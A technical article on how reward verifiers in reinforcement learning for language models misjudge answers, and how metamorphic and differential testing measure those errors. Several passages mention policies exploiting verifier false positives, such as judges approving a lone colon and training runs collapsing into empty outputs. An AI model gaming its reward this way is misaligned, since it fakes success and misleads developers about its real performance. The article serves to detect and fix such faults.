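# Verifier disagreement and metamorphic testing of reward functions in language-model reinforcement learning

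## How a verifier becomes a reward and how it errs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, a checking program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where checking takes little computation and nobody has to read the output. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper behind a family of openly released models, introduced the name. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, during a training run whose rewards all came from hand-written checking rules.

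The model being trained is the *policy*, and each response it produces during training is a *rollout*. The *verifier* is the program or second model that accepts or rejects a rollout, which sets its reward. Verifiers sometimes accept incorrect responses and reject correct ones, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish these mistakes from correct verdicts.

### From a verdict to an update

The algorithm in DeepSeek-R1 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt, the policy writes a group of G rollouts. The verifier gives rollout number i a reward r_i, which is 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

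$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, A_i, is the rollout's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an accepted final answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is unsound. To keep the steps small, the algorithm caps how much a single update can gain by shifting a rollout's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

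DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of 16 rollouts. If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. A wrong rollout that the verifier accepts gets the same +1.73 as a correct one.

If the verifier accepts only 1 of the 16 rollouts, that rollout's advantage is +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the field, explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts get the same verdict. A single mistaken acceptance on a problem the policy cannot yet solve therefore gets the largest advantage possible in a group of 16. When all 16 rollouts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, so a verifier that rejects every correct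 response to a prompt effectively removes that prompt from the training data.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. People can read only a tiny fraction of them.

### Answer checkers, unit tests and model judges

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, distinguish three main kinds of verifier.

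An *answer checker* extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics reward worked this way, and the policy was instructed to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box. Answer checkers typically err by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", and reports that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average across several training datasets. Checkers accept wrong answers much less often. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four answer checkers and found one that accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because its tolerance is one ten-thousandth of the reference.

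*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. They accept a wrong program whenever no test reaches the fault. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list fails on lists of only negative numbers if it starts its running maximum at zero, but a test suite without such a list will reward it. Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, a set of repairs to real software projects. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. According to the news site The Decoder, these tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task never described. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

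A *model judge* is a language model that reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and gives a verdict. It can handle units and notation that hand-written rules cannot. It can also fail in ways that no rule would. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Huang and colleagues found that small judges sometimes overthink easy cases and reject correct answers that a simple rule would accept. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

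A tester has to measure both how often a verifier rejects correct responses and how often it accepts wrong ones, because the kind of verifier is at most a weak guide to which error is more common. Some of the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect fit the pattern that rules err by rejecting and judges by accepting. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But in another of their studies, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

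Most of these errors recur whenever the prompt or response has a particular property, such as a change of units, a reference of 10,000 or more, or a list without positive numbers. An error rate alone doesn't show this pattern. Gupta and Joshi call such an error *systematic*. They call an error *random* if, given whether the response is correct, nothing else about the prompt or response helps to predict it. A systematic false positive becomes *exploitable* when the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it. The colon error is exploitable because any policy can write a colon. The 10,001 error seems much less useful to a policy, because triggering it requires an answer that is already almost exactly right.

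### The error rates on one table

Measuring a verifier's error rate requires a *trusted check*, a more reliable and more expensive judgement of correctness, such as an expert's reading or a far larger test suite. It also requires a definition of "correct". Accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is an error if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

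Suppose the trusted check finds 400 of 1,000 rollouts correct, and the verifier accepts 360 of those 400 along with 30 wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects: 40 of 400, or 10%.
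- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts: 30 of 600, or 5%.
- The **false share** is the share of accepted responses that are wrong: 30 of 390, or 7.7%.
- **Youden's J** is 1 minus FPR minus FNR: 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85.

The verifier rewarded 390 of the 1,000 rollouts, so the mean reward is 39%. The trusted check would have rewarded 40%. The difference between the two, the *reward gap*, is therefore −1 percentage point, although the verifier got 70 rollouts wrong. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the average, so a small gap is weak evidence that a verifier is good.

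The FPR and the false share are easy to confuse because both have the same 30 rollouts as the numerator, but their denominators differ. The false share depends heavily on how good the policy is. If a weaker policy gets only 100 of 1,000 rollouts correct, the same verifier, with unchanged error rates, accepts 90 correct responses and 45 wrong ones. The FPR is still 5%, but the false share is now 33%.

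Many papers report *precision*, which is 1 minus the false share, and *recall*, which is 1 minus the FNR. Huang and colleagues measured a precision above 99% for rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, but the same checkers could have lower precision on responses from a policy that is usually wrong. The FPR and FNR can also change with the policy. In the same study, recall fell as the model writing the responses got stronger, apparently because stronger models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

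J measures how well the verifier separates right from wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it as the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 90% − 5%, or 0.85. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0 the verifier accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and below 0 it accepts wrong responses more often. Accuracy is a poorer guide, because a program that rejected everything would have a J of 0 but still be right on 600 of 1,000 rollouts, compared with 930 for the verifier in the table.

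J also links the policy's real performance to the reward on the training curve:

$$\text{mean reward} = (1 - \text{FNR}) - J \times \text{share of wrong rollouts}$$

With the table's numbers, this is 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.39. As long as the two error rates stay constant, each percentage point of real improvement raises the reward by 0.85 points. In Rad and colleagues' model, the sign of J determines whether training improves or degrades the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) puts J well above zero for weak but usable test suites.

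The table assumes that the verifier returned a verdict on every rollout, but real verifiers sometimes crash or time out. A report of results should therefore list *coverage*, the share of inputs that get any verdict, separately. Otherwise a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have an FPR of zero.

### Testing without the right verdict

Filling in the table requires the correct verdict on every rollout, which is what the verifier is supposed to provide. A tester who could easily get reliable verdicts from another source would do better to train on them directly. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is whatever tells the tester the correct output.

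One option is to pay for a trusted source of labels, or oracle, on a sample of responses. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 8,000 responses and compared its labels with human judgements on 1,000 of them. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93. The method works, but each label costs money, and the labelling model's own accuracy has to be checked.

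*Metamorphic testing* can find some errors without labels. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the program's route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. The program in their example has a bug that overwrites the best distance found so far with the newest one, even when the newest is longer. Swapping the endpoints makes the bug cause errors at different points, so the two distances differ and the tester knows that the program is faulty without knowing the true distance.

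Chen and colleagues presented metamorphic testing chiefly as a way to get more out of tests that a program had already passed. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that it has since been used mainly on systems that lack an oracle. As they describe it, the tester picks a source input, transforms it in a known way, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the outputs stand in the required relation, called the *metamorphic relation*. This relation can require the output to change in a specific way or to stay the same. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, give the example of the factorial function, where the output for n + 1 must be n + 1 times the output for n.

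A program can pass a metamorphic test and still be wrong; for example, a route program that always returned zero would pass the swap test every time. A violation proves a fault somewhere, but only if the relation holds without exception, and the swap relation may not hold in a network with one-way streets. Exact relations are harder to find for language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, manually reviewed 937 violations from tests built on edits such as paraphrases and synonyms, and judged only about 60% to be real faults.

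Metamorphic testing suits verifiers better than that figure suggests, at least for mathematical answers, because many rewrites of such an answer are exactly equivalent. For example, a checker that accepts "1/2" should accept "0.5". In general, a broken relation shows that one of two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. If the tester starts from the reference answer, however, the rewrite is correct by construction, so a rejection is a *certified error* and needs no human label. Xin's audit of answer checkers is based on this idea.

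Certified errors show that a verifier fails on a certain form of answer, but they do not fill in the table, because the FNR also depends on how often the policy writes that form. This suggests starting with the evidence that is easiest to collect. An evaluator can first test the verifier on constructed cases, then compare it with another verifier on real rollouts, where each disagreement marks a response that at least one of them has misjudged. Auditing a sample with the trusted check then yields an FPR and an FNR. The evaluator interprets those rates for the training run in question and monitors the run, because the policy's responses change as it learns and the rates can change with them. The evaluator stops the run if the measurements cross a limit, preferably one fixed before it began.

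## Testing an answer checker with rewrites that should not change its verdict

A tester can alter a reference answer in ways that keep or change its value, and so know whether an answer checker should accept the result. Suppose the reference is one half, written `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the notation that most mathematics datasets use. The checker should accept `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which is the same fraction printed larger, and reject `\frac{3}{2}`. A tester can generate thousands of such cases from the references in a training set, without running the policy.

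The procedure goes like this:

1. Write down which forms of answer the checker should accept, such as fractions, decimals, sets or answers with units. Xin calls this list the checker's *contract*.
2. Write transformations that preserve an answer's meaning, for example by adding a trailing space or turning 1/2 into 2/4, and others that change it, for example by adding 1 or dropping an element from a set.
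3. Apply every transformation to every reference answer it fits, and keep an unchanged copy of each reference as a control.
4. Run the checker on each pair of reference and rewrite, with a time limit, and record whether it accepts, rejects, crashes or times out.
5. Sort the failures by transformation, then look for a property that they share, such as the size of the number.

The control in step 3 is easy to skip, but it can catch serious faults. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker adapted from the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models, runs the same extraction function on the response and the reference. If the text contains no box and no phrase like "the answer is", the function returns the last number it finds. It therefore reads a reference stored as a bare `\frac{1}{2}` as 2, so the checker rejects a boxed `\frac{1}{2}` and accepts a boxed 2. Datasets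 that store their references in a box avoid this problem. A tester would notice it within minutes by submitting each reference as its own answer.

### What makes an error certified

If a transformation T preserves the meaning of a reference answer g, then T(g) denotes the same mathematical object as g, so a checker that rejects T(g) has produced a certified false negative. If a transformation T′ changes the meaning, T′(g) is wrong by construction, and accepting it is a certified false positive.

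The certificate covers only the comparison between an answer and the answer key. If the key is wrong, T(g) still fairly tests whether the checker recognises a match, but the policy earns its reward for a wrong answer and no rewrite will reveal the mistake. Gupta and Joshi therefore list wrong references as a separate source of error.

The certificate also depends on the transformation being correct for every answer it is applied to. Reordering the elements preserves the set {1, 2} but changes the point (1, 2). Flipping the sign changes most answers, but not 0 or ±√2. One faulty transformation can produce thousands of false "certified" errors, so it is worth checking a few dozen rewrites by hand before trusting the totals.

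Constructed cases also work on model judges, although the useful ones are different. Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of bad answer, including empty strings and garbled text, from about 471 problems. These answers easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, while judges trained to output a verdict directly were much harder to fool. A suite made only of rewrites can miss errors on such answers. Xin's suite, for example, automatically discards empty rewrites.

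### Xin's audit of four checkers

The largest published test of this kind is Xin's audit of September 2026. It started from 4,990 distinct reference answers, most of them from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Big-Math (a large collection from many sources). Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in those three datasets, too few to test. Xin then applied 43 transformations, grouped into 14 classes, and ran four checkers on the results. Each checker judged 76,855 pairs, for a total of 307,420 verdicts.

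Two of the checkers are settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. One setting looks for LaTeX in the response, and the other looks for plain expressions such as "1/2". The third checker, a string normalizer derived from DeepSeekMath's code, cleans up both answers and compares them as text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance, then symbolic algebra in SymPy, a free computer algebra library.

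| Checker | Equivalent rewrites within its contract | Accepted | Coverage | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

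Every rewrite in the table is a correct answer, so a perfect checker would accept them all. Earlier guidance from Hugging Face put one evaluation program's acceptance rate at about 94% and attributed the failures to difficulties in parsing LaTeX. Xin's breakdown suggests a simpler cause, because both Math-Verify settings reject `\frac{1}{2}` when a period or a line break follows it. If this causes most of the failures, a few lines of code that trim the ends of the string would fix them without a better LaTeX parser.

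The 93.0% is a share of failures, though, so it partly depends on which tests Xin chose to run. Whitespace and punctuation rewrites were 15,704 of the 31,266 cases for that setting, or about half, and the setting rejected 37.2% of them. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, but there were only 634 of those, so they made up just 3.8% of the failures. If the suite had included equal numbers of each, both would have produced about the same number of failures.

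The spread from 53.8% to 95.2% should be treated with similar caution. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but the counts in the table differ because each checker is tested only on the classes in its contract. Removing the 2,000 generated answers also narrows the gap. On the remaining references, the cascade accepts 88.3%, the string normalizer 87.8%, Math-Verify with LaTeX 84.1% and Math-Verify with plain expressions 57.5%. Xin writes that this preserves the order of the checkers, but the top two swap places. The large difference between the two Math-Verify settings remains. This is probably the most useful result for someone choosing a reward, because it shows that it is hard to predict which answers will be rewarded from the library's name alone.

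### Which rejections count as errors

Xin scored each checker using a *contract matrix*, a table showing which classes of rewrite each checker is supposed to handle. The string normalizer rejected all 634 rewrites of sets. It is not supposed to handle sets, so Xin reported these rejections separately and did not count them as defects.

Whether a checker should accept some other rewrites depends on what the surrounding program is meant to do. For example, if an answer arrives inside a box, removing the box could be the job of the checker or of an earlier step. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, its plain setting accepted 8.0%, and the string normalizer accepted none. For scientific notation, the acceptance rates were 100%, 0% and 0%. Xin treats these as differences in specification.

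That is a sensible way to assign blame, but the policy loses the reward whichever part is at fault. If a training program passes boxed answers straight to the string normalizer, every correct answer earns zero, even though the normalizer is working as designed. Someone testing a reward function should therefore run the whole path from response to reward, then use the matrix to decide which part to repair.

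The same ambiguity affects false positives. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran 100 constructed answers through Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labeled wrong. All 10 gave the right value in the prose but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's contract required. Math-Verify tries to find answers in any format, so these are arguably not errors under its own contract.

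A few evaluators write down which answers their checker should treat as equivalent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, prints the instructions to its model judge. The judge must accept equivalent fractions and, when the question asks for an unordered set, elements in any order. It may accept an approximation only if the question or reference permits one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) states a much stricter rule for MATH, under which `\frac12` matches `\frac{1}{2}` but 0.5 does not, and warns that the rule may mislabel equivalent forms. Because the rule is written down, a tester can tell that a rejected 0.5 is a known limitation and not a bug.

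Xin's matrix exempts the plain setting of Math-Verify from handling `\dfrac`, because that setting isn't meant to read LaTeX. But the setting was apparently still scored on `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a period, since every checker is expected to handle an added period. A rejection there may come from the LaTeX rather than the period, so the 53.8% is probably too harsh. A better matrix would record the form of the reference answer as well as the type of rewrite.

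The documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* raises more doubts about the library's scores. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the default, but according to the documentation, the default combines the LaTeX and plain extractors, which Xin did not test together. The documentation also requires LaTeX to sit between delimiters, and it lists single dollar signs as delimiters for one line only. If the audit wrapped each rewrite in single dollar signs, an added line break would have broken that rule. For rewards, Hugging Face recommends switching off some of the library's clean-up, including an option called "nits" that seems to cover stray spaces and dots, so that the policy has to write fully valid LaTeX. Xin therefore counts as failure some of the strictness that a developer following this advice would choose deliberately.

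### Counting crashes apart from rejections

Xin ran every comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts as separate outcomes, which helps distinguish parser failures from wrong verdicts. The SymPy cascade accepted all 27,299 equivalent rewrites on which it returned a verdict, out of 31,266. It returned no verdict on the other 3,967, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewrites of sets. The parser therefore needs repair. The cascade's rules for equality made no mistakes here, though someone who saw only the 87.3% acceptance rate might start loosening them.

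The confusion is more dangerous with wrong answers, because a crash looks like a correct rejection. Ray tested jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of data, on 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests from a model to another program). It accepted none, which would give an FPR of zero. But it also failed to parse any of the 80 strings, so its coverage was zero and the test doesn't show which calls it would accept. The test set had no correct tool calls, so calculating the FNR would mean dividing by zero, and Ray lists it as not applicable. Reporting both rates as 0% would wrongly suggest that the library made no errors.

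Some checkers report crashes as mismatches. cobi-inc's *Math Grader*, an open-source answer checker, calls SymPy inside a block that catches every exception and then returns "not equal". A tester has to log the exception inside that block to distinguish a parser failure from a real mismatch. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, has a separate error status, which makes the two much easier to tell apart.

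During training, the program must give the rollout a reward even after a crash, usually zero. The cascade's FNR was 0% on the rewrites it judged, but it is 12.7% on the same test if every crash earns zero reward. Both rates are worth reporting, but the second is the one that would apply during training.

### An off-by-one error that depends on size

The SymPy cascade's numerical stage accepts an answer a for a reference r if the difference is small relative to the reference:

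$$|a - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|$$

For a reference of 9,999, the largest difference allowed is 0.9999, so the checker rejects 10,000, which is off by 1. For a reference of 10,000, the limit is exactly 1, and the checker accepts 10,001. It also accepts off-by-one answers for every larger reference, and at 1,000,000 it accepts any answer within 100.

Xin's results match the arithmetic. The cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The other three checkers accepted none at any size. The cascade's overall acceptance rate was 16.0% (206 of 1,287), but that rate depends only on the share of large references in the test set. A set of school word problems with small answers would have produced 0%. This is why step 5 is to look for a property the failures share after sorting them by transformation.

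In general, off-by-one answers start to pass when the reference reaches 1 divided by the tolerance. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another evaluator, gives a default tolerance of one in a billion, which raises that threshold to a billion. However, the tighter tolerance can reject rounded answers. If the reference is 600/7 and the policy answers 85.71, the relative error is about 0.00005, which is within the cascade's tolerance but not HKUST-NLP's. Whether 85.71 should be rewarded depends on whether the problem asked for an exact answer.

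Whole numbers rarely need tolerance. cobi-inc's grader requires an exact match when the reference is an integer, which removes the off-by-one fault. Its documentation also rules out decimal equivalents, so a tester should check whether it accepts 64.0 when the reference is 64.

Small differences in code can change which answers pass. ModelScope's checker has the same tolerance of 0.0001 but uses a Python function that multiplies it by the larger of the two numbers. For a reference of 9,999 and an answer of 10,000, the allowance is then 1, and the answer passes. A tester should try answers both above and below the reference, on each side of the expected threshold. To allow for percentages, the same code also compares the answer with the reference divided by 100 and multiplied by 100. This accepts 0.5 for 50%, but if a problem asks for a number of people and the reference is 50, an answer of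 5,000 also earns full reward. A transformation that multiplies the answer by 100 would reveal this error, while a test suite limited to off-by-one errors would miss it.

### When equivalence is open to dispute

Xin's suite includes unreduced fractions among its meaning-preserving rewrites, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 of them, but cobi-inc's grader deliberately rejects them because, according to a comment in its code, unreduced fractions shouldn't be marked correct.

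Whether a checker should accept an equivalent form of the reference answer should depend on the wording of the problem. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), the paper that introduced MATH, relied on formatting rules to give each problem one unique answer, so that a program could grade by comparing text. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) notes that MATH-500 problems often still specify the form, for instance by asking for a common fraction, and that the reference answer follows it. If a problem asks for simplest form, 12/36 does not fully answer it and the checker is right to reject it, but the same rejection is an error if the problem asks only for a probability.

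A transformation applied only to the reference answer cannot account for whether the problem requires a specific form. The simplest remedy is to search the problem texts for phrases like "simplest form", "common fraction" or "nearest tenth", and exclude those problems from tests that change the answer's form. This seems worth an hour's work before reporting thousands of certified errors.

A checker's designers can also have a good reason to reject a mathematically correct answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of correct answers that checkers reject, counts the rejection of k < −5 as a false negative when the reference is (−∞, −5). Hugging Face's documentation describes the same behaviour in Math-Verify as intentional. The library rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval, because a policy asked to solve an inequality could otherwise be rewarded for copying it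 from the question. It accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality. A metamorphic test that swaps answer and reference would therefore report a deliberate defence in this library as a bug.

Rounding is even less clear-cut. Xu and colleagues' examples of false negatives include an answer of 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%, and teachers would disagree about whether to accept it. Such a case belongs in a certified suite only if the problem says how to round. All of these errors are certified only relative to a stated contract, which is a good reason to publish the contract alongside the rates, as Xin did, so others can object to particular entries.

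### From rewrites to an error rate on real outputs

Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 20.1% of the equivalent rewrites in Xin's suite, but this figure is not an estimate of its false-negative rate in training. The suite applies each transformation to every reference it fits, so a trailing line break appears thousands of times, although a real policy might almost never write one.

The false negative rate measured on rewrites can be higher or lower than the rate on real responses. Huang and colleagues tested Math-Verify on responses from a strong reasoning model. It rejected between 5% and 12% of correct answers on four mathematics datasets, well below the audit's 20.1% on rewrites, and 53% on a set of general science questions. Xin suggests that the audit gives a lower bound on the false negative rate for real outputs, but the mathematics results don't fit that. Those results may come from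 a different configuration, however.

To turn them into an estimate, weight each form by how often it occurs:

$$\text{FNR} = \sum_f p_f \times r_f$$

Here p_f is the share of the policy's correct outputs that have form f, and r_f is the share of those outputs that the checker rejects. Each output must belong to exactly one form. Suppose 2% of correct outputs end in stray whitespace or punctuation, and the checker rejects 37.2% of those. These rejections add 0.02 × 0.372, or about 0.74 percentage points, to the FNR. If another 1% are sets written differently from the reference, and the checker rejects 37.5% of those, they add about 0.38 points. If the checker accepts all other correct outputs, the FNR is about 1.1%.

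The calculation works better with individual rewrites than with classes. Xin's 37.2% for the whitespace class is an average over about three rewrites per reference. If the checker always rejects a trailing period, and trailing periods are the only stray punctuation this policy writes, the same 2% of outputs adds 2 points to the FNR instead of 0.74.

To estimate p_f, the tester should count forms in the text that reaches the comparison step, because extraction has already removed details such as a period outside the box. Counting only accepted outputs gives too low an estimate, since the checker has already rejected some correct outputs in that form. In the example above, the form makes up 2% of correct outputs but only about 1.3% of accepted ones, and a form that the checker always rejects would not appear at all. A labelled sample of real outputs avoids this bias.

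Real outputs also contain forms that nobody thought to put in the suite. Xu and colleagues took 226,000 responses that one rule-based checker had rejected, had two language models re-grade them, and found 87,000 correct, or 38.5%. This is a share of rejections, so it is not an FNR. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, ahead of formatting and notation. For example, one reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model had answered "odd". A mechanical rule probably couldn't generate that pair and guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

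Other failures, once observed, are easy to turn into new tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy failed to match `-4in` with `-4n\mathrm{i}`, where the letters are in a different order and one i is upright. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that two graders rejected a bare "C" because the reference was `\text{(C)}`. In the same audit, Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` as a match for `\frac{1}{4}`, although its LaTeX setting had accepted all 4,146 rewrites of that type in Xin's audit. The most likely explanation is a difference in configuration or in how the answers were passed to the library. Published rates for a checker are therefore a poor substitute for running the suite on the exact code that will compute the reward.

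The same weighting can be used to estimate false positives. If 3% of a policy's wrong answers miss by exactly one, and 16% of those have references of 10,000 or more, the cascade's fault adds 0.03 × 0.16, or about half a percentage point, to the FPR. But a low weight is less reassuring for false positives, because training can raise it. For example, wrongly accepting an empty answer has zero weight if the policy never leaves its answer empty today. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a model judge in which 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Any certified false positive that a policy could easily learn to write is worth fixing before training, even if it is rare in current outputs.

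## Comparing two verifiers and interpreting their disagreements

Rewrites test a verifier only on answer forms the tester thought of in advance. To find errors on a policy's actual outputs, a tester can run a second verifier on the same rollouts and read those where the verdicts differ. Software engineers call this *differential testing*. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL gave the same randomly generated programs to several C compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, the engineers had found a likely bug without working out the right result by hand.

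For a reward function, the procedure needs only a batch of saved rollouts with their prompts and reference answers. The tester runs both verifiers on every rollout and records each verdict, the answer each verifier extracted, and any crash or timeout. The tester then applies the trusted check to the rollouts where the verdicts differ and groups them by cause. The extracted answers often show whether the verifiers extracted different answers or compared the same answer differently.

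McKeeman warns that two compilers can differ and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices open. A tester comparing two verifiers therefore has to choose one definition of what the reward should treat as correct before counting either verifier's errors. Under a single definition, two opposite verdicts on the same response cannot both be right.

### What a disagreement proves

Take the verifier from the table in the first section, which misjudged 70 of 1,000 rollouts, and call it A. Suppose a second verifier, B, judges the same rollouts:

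| A | B | Rollouts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 355 | 350 | 5 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 585 | 20 | 565 |

Before any labelling, the tester sees only the first three columns. The verifiers disagree on 60 rollouts, a *disagreement rate* of 6%. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they have made at least 60 errors between them, and the worse one has made at least 30. In general, let e_A and e_B be the shares of all responses that each verifier misjudges, w the share that both misjudge, and d the disagreement rate. Then

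$$e_A + e_B = d + 2w$$

and the larger of the two error rates is at least d/2. Here that minimum is 3%, while A's actual error rate is 7%.

The disagreement rate between two verifiers can serve as a simple alarm. If each verifier may misjudge at most 2% of responses and they disagree on more than 4% of a batch, at least one of them fails the requirement on that batch. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the idea to groups of model judges by computing every set of accuracy scores for the judges that is logically consistent with their answers. This alarm never goes off falsely, but it doesn't identify which judge is at fault. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), applied it to two judges that compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses. Their disagreements alone ruled out the possibility that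 both judges were more than 46% accurate on each of the three possible labels.

Labelling the disagreements gives the exact difference between the two error rates, because the errors that both verifiers make cancel. In the table, A is wrong on 45 of the 60 disagreements and B on 15, so A misjudges 30 more of the 1,000 rollouts, a difference of 3 percentage points. The tester learns this from 60 labels instead of 1,000. The labels also show that A makes 20 more false positives and 10 more false negatives than B. Calculating the difference in FPR also requires the total number of wrong rollouts.

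An error rate measured only on rollouts where the verifiers disagree doesn't apply to the rollouts where they agree. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the responses that verifiers disagreed on were wrong.

A high agreement rate doesn't show that two verifiers are accurate. Two copies of the same program always agree, however bad the program is, and the equation requires only that w not exceed 1 − d. Xin's audit shows how many errors the disagreement rate can miss, because every rejection of an equivalent rewrite there was an error. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites, so the worse one erred on at least 25%. Summing Xin's counts gives actual error rates of about 58% for the plain setting and 20% for the LaTeX setting, with both rejecting about 14% of rewrites. These figures include forms outside the plain setting's contract.

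Xin's string normalizer and SymPy cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged, but that figure excludes 3,967 rewrites on which the cascade returned no verdict. Xin's counts imply that the normalizer rejected nearly all of those. In a training program that gives zero reward after a crash, the two verifiers would agree on more than 99% of the rewrites, but both would give zero reward to about 13% of them, even though those rewrites are correct.

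### Estimating error rates without labels

Under some conditions, a tester can estimate both verifiers' error rates without any labels. The method comes from medicine, where researchers often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it.

Two verifiers have four error rates between them, and the share of correct responses, π, is a fifth unknown. The data are the shares of the four verdict combinations, but these add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. Suppose also that the verifiers' errors are *independent given correctness*: among correct responses, knowing that A erred says nothing about whether B erred, and the same holds among wrong ones. Each share then gives an equation, such as

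$$P(\text{both accept}) = \pi(1-\text{FNR}_A)(1-\text{FNR}_B) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_A\,\text{FPR}_B$$

Three equations cannot determine five unknowns. Adding a second population of responses or more verifiers can supply enough equations:

| Design | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two verifiers, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two verifiers, two populations | 6 | 6 |
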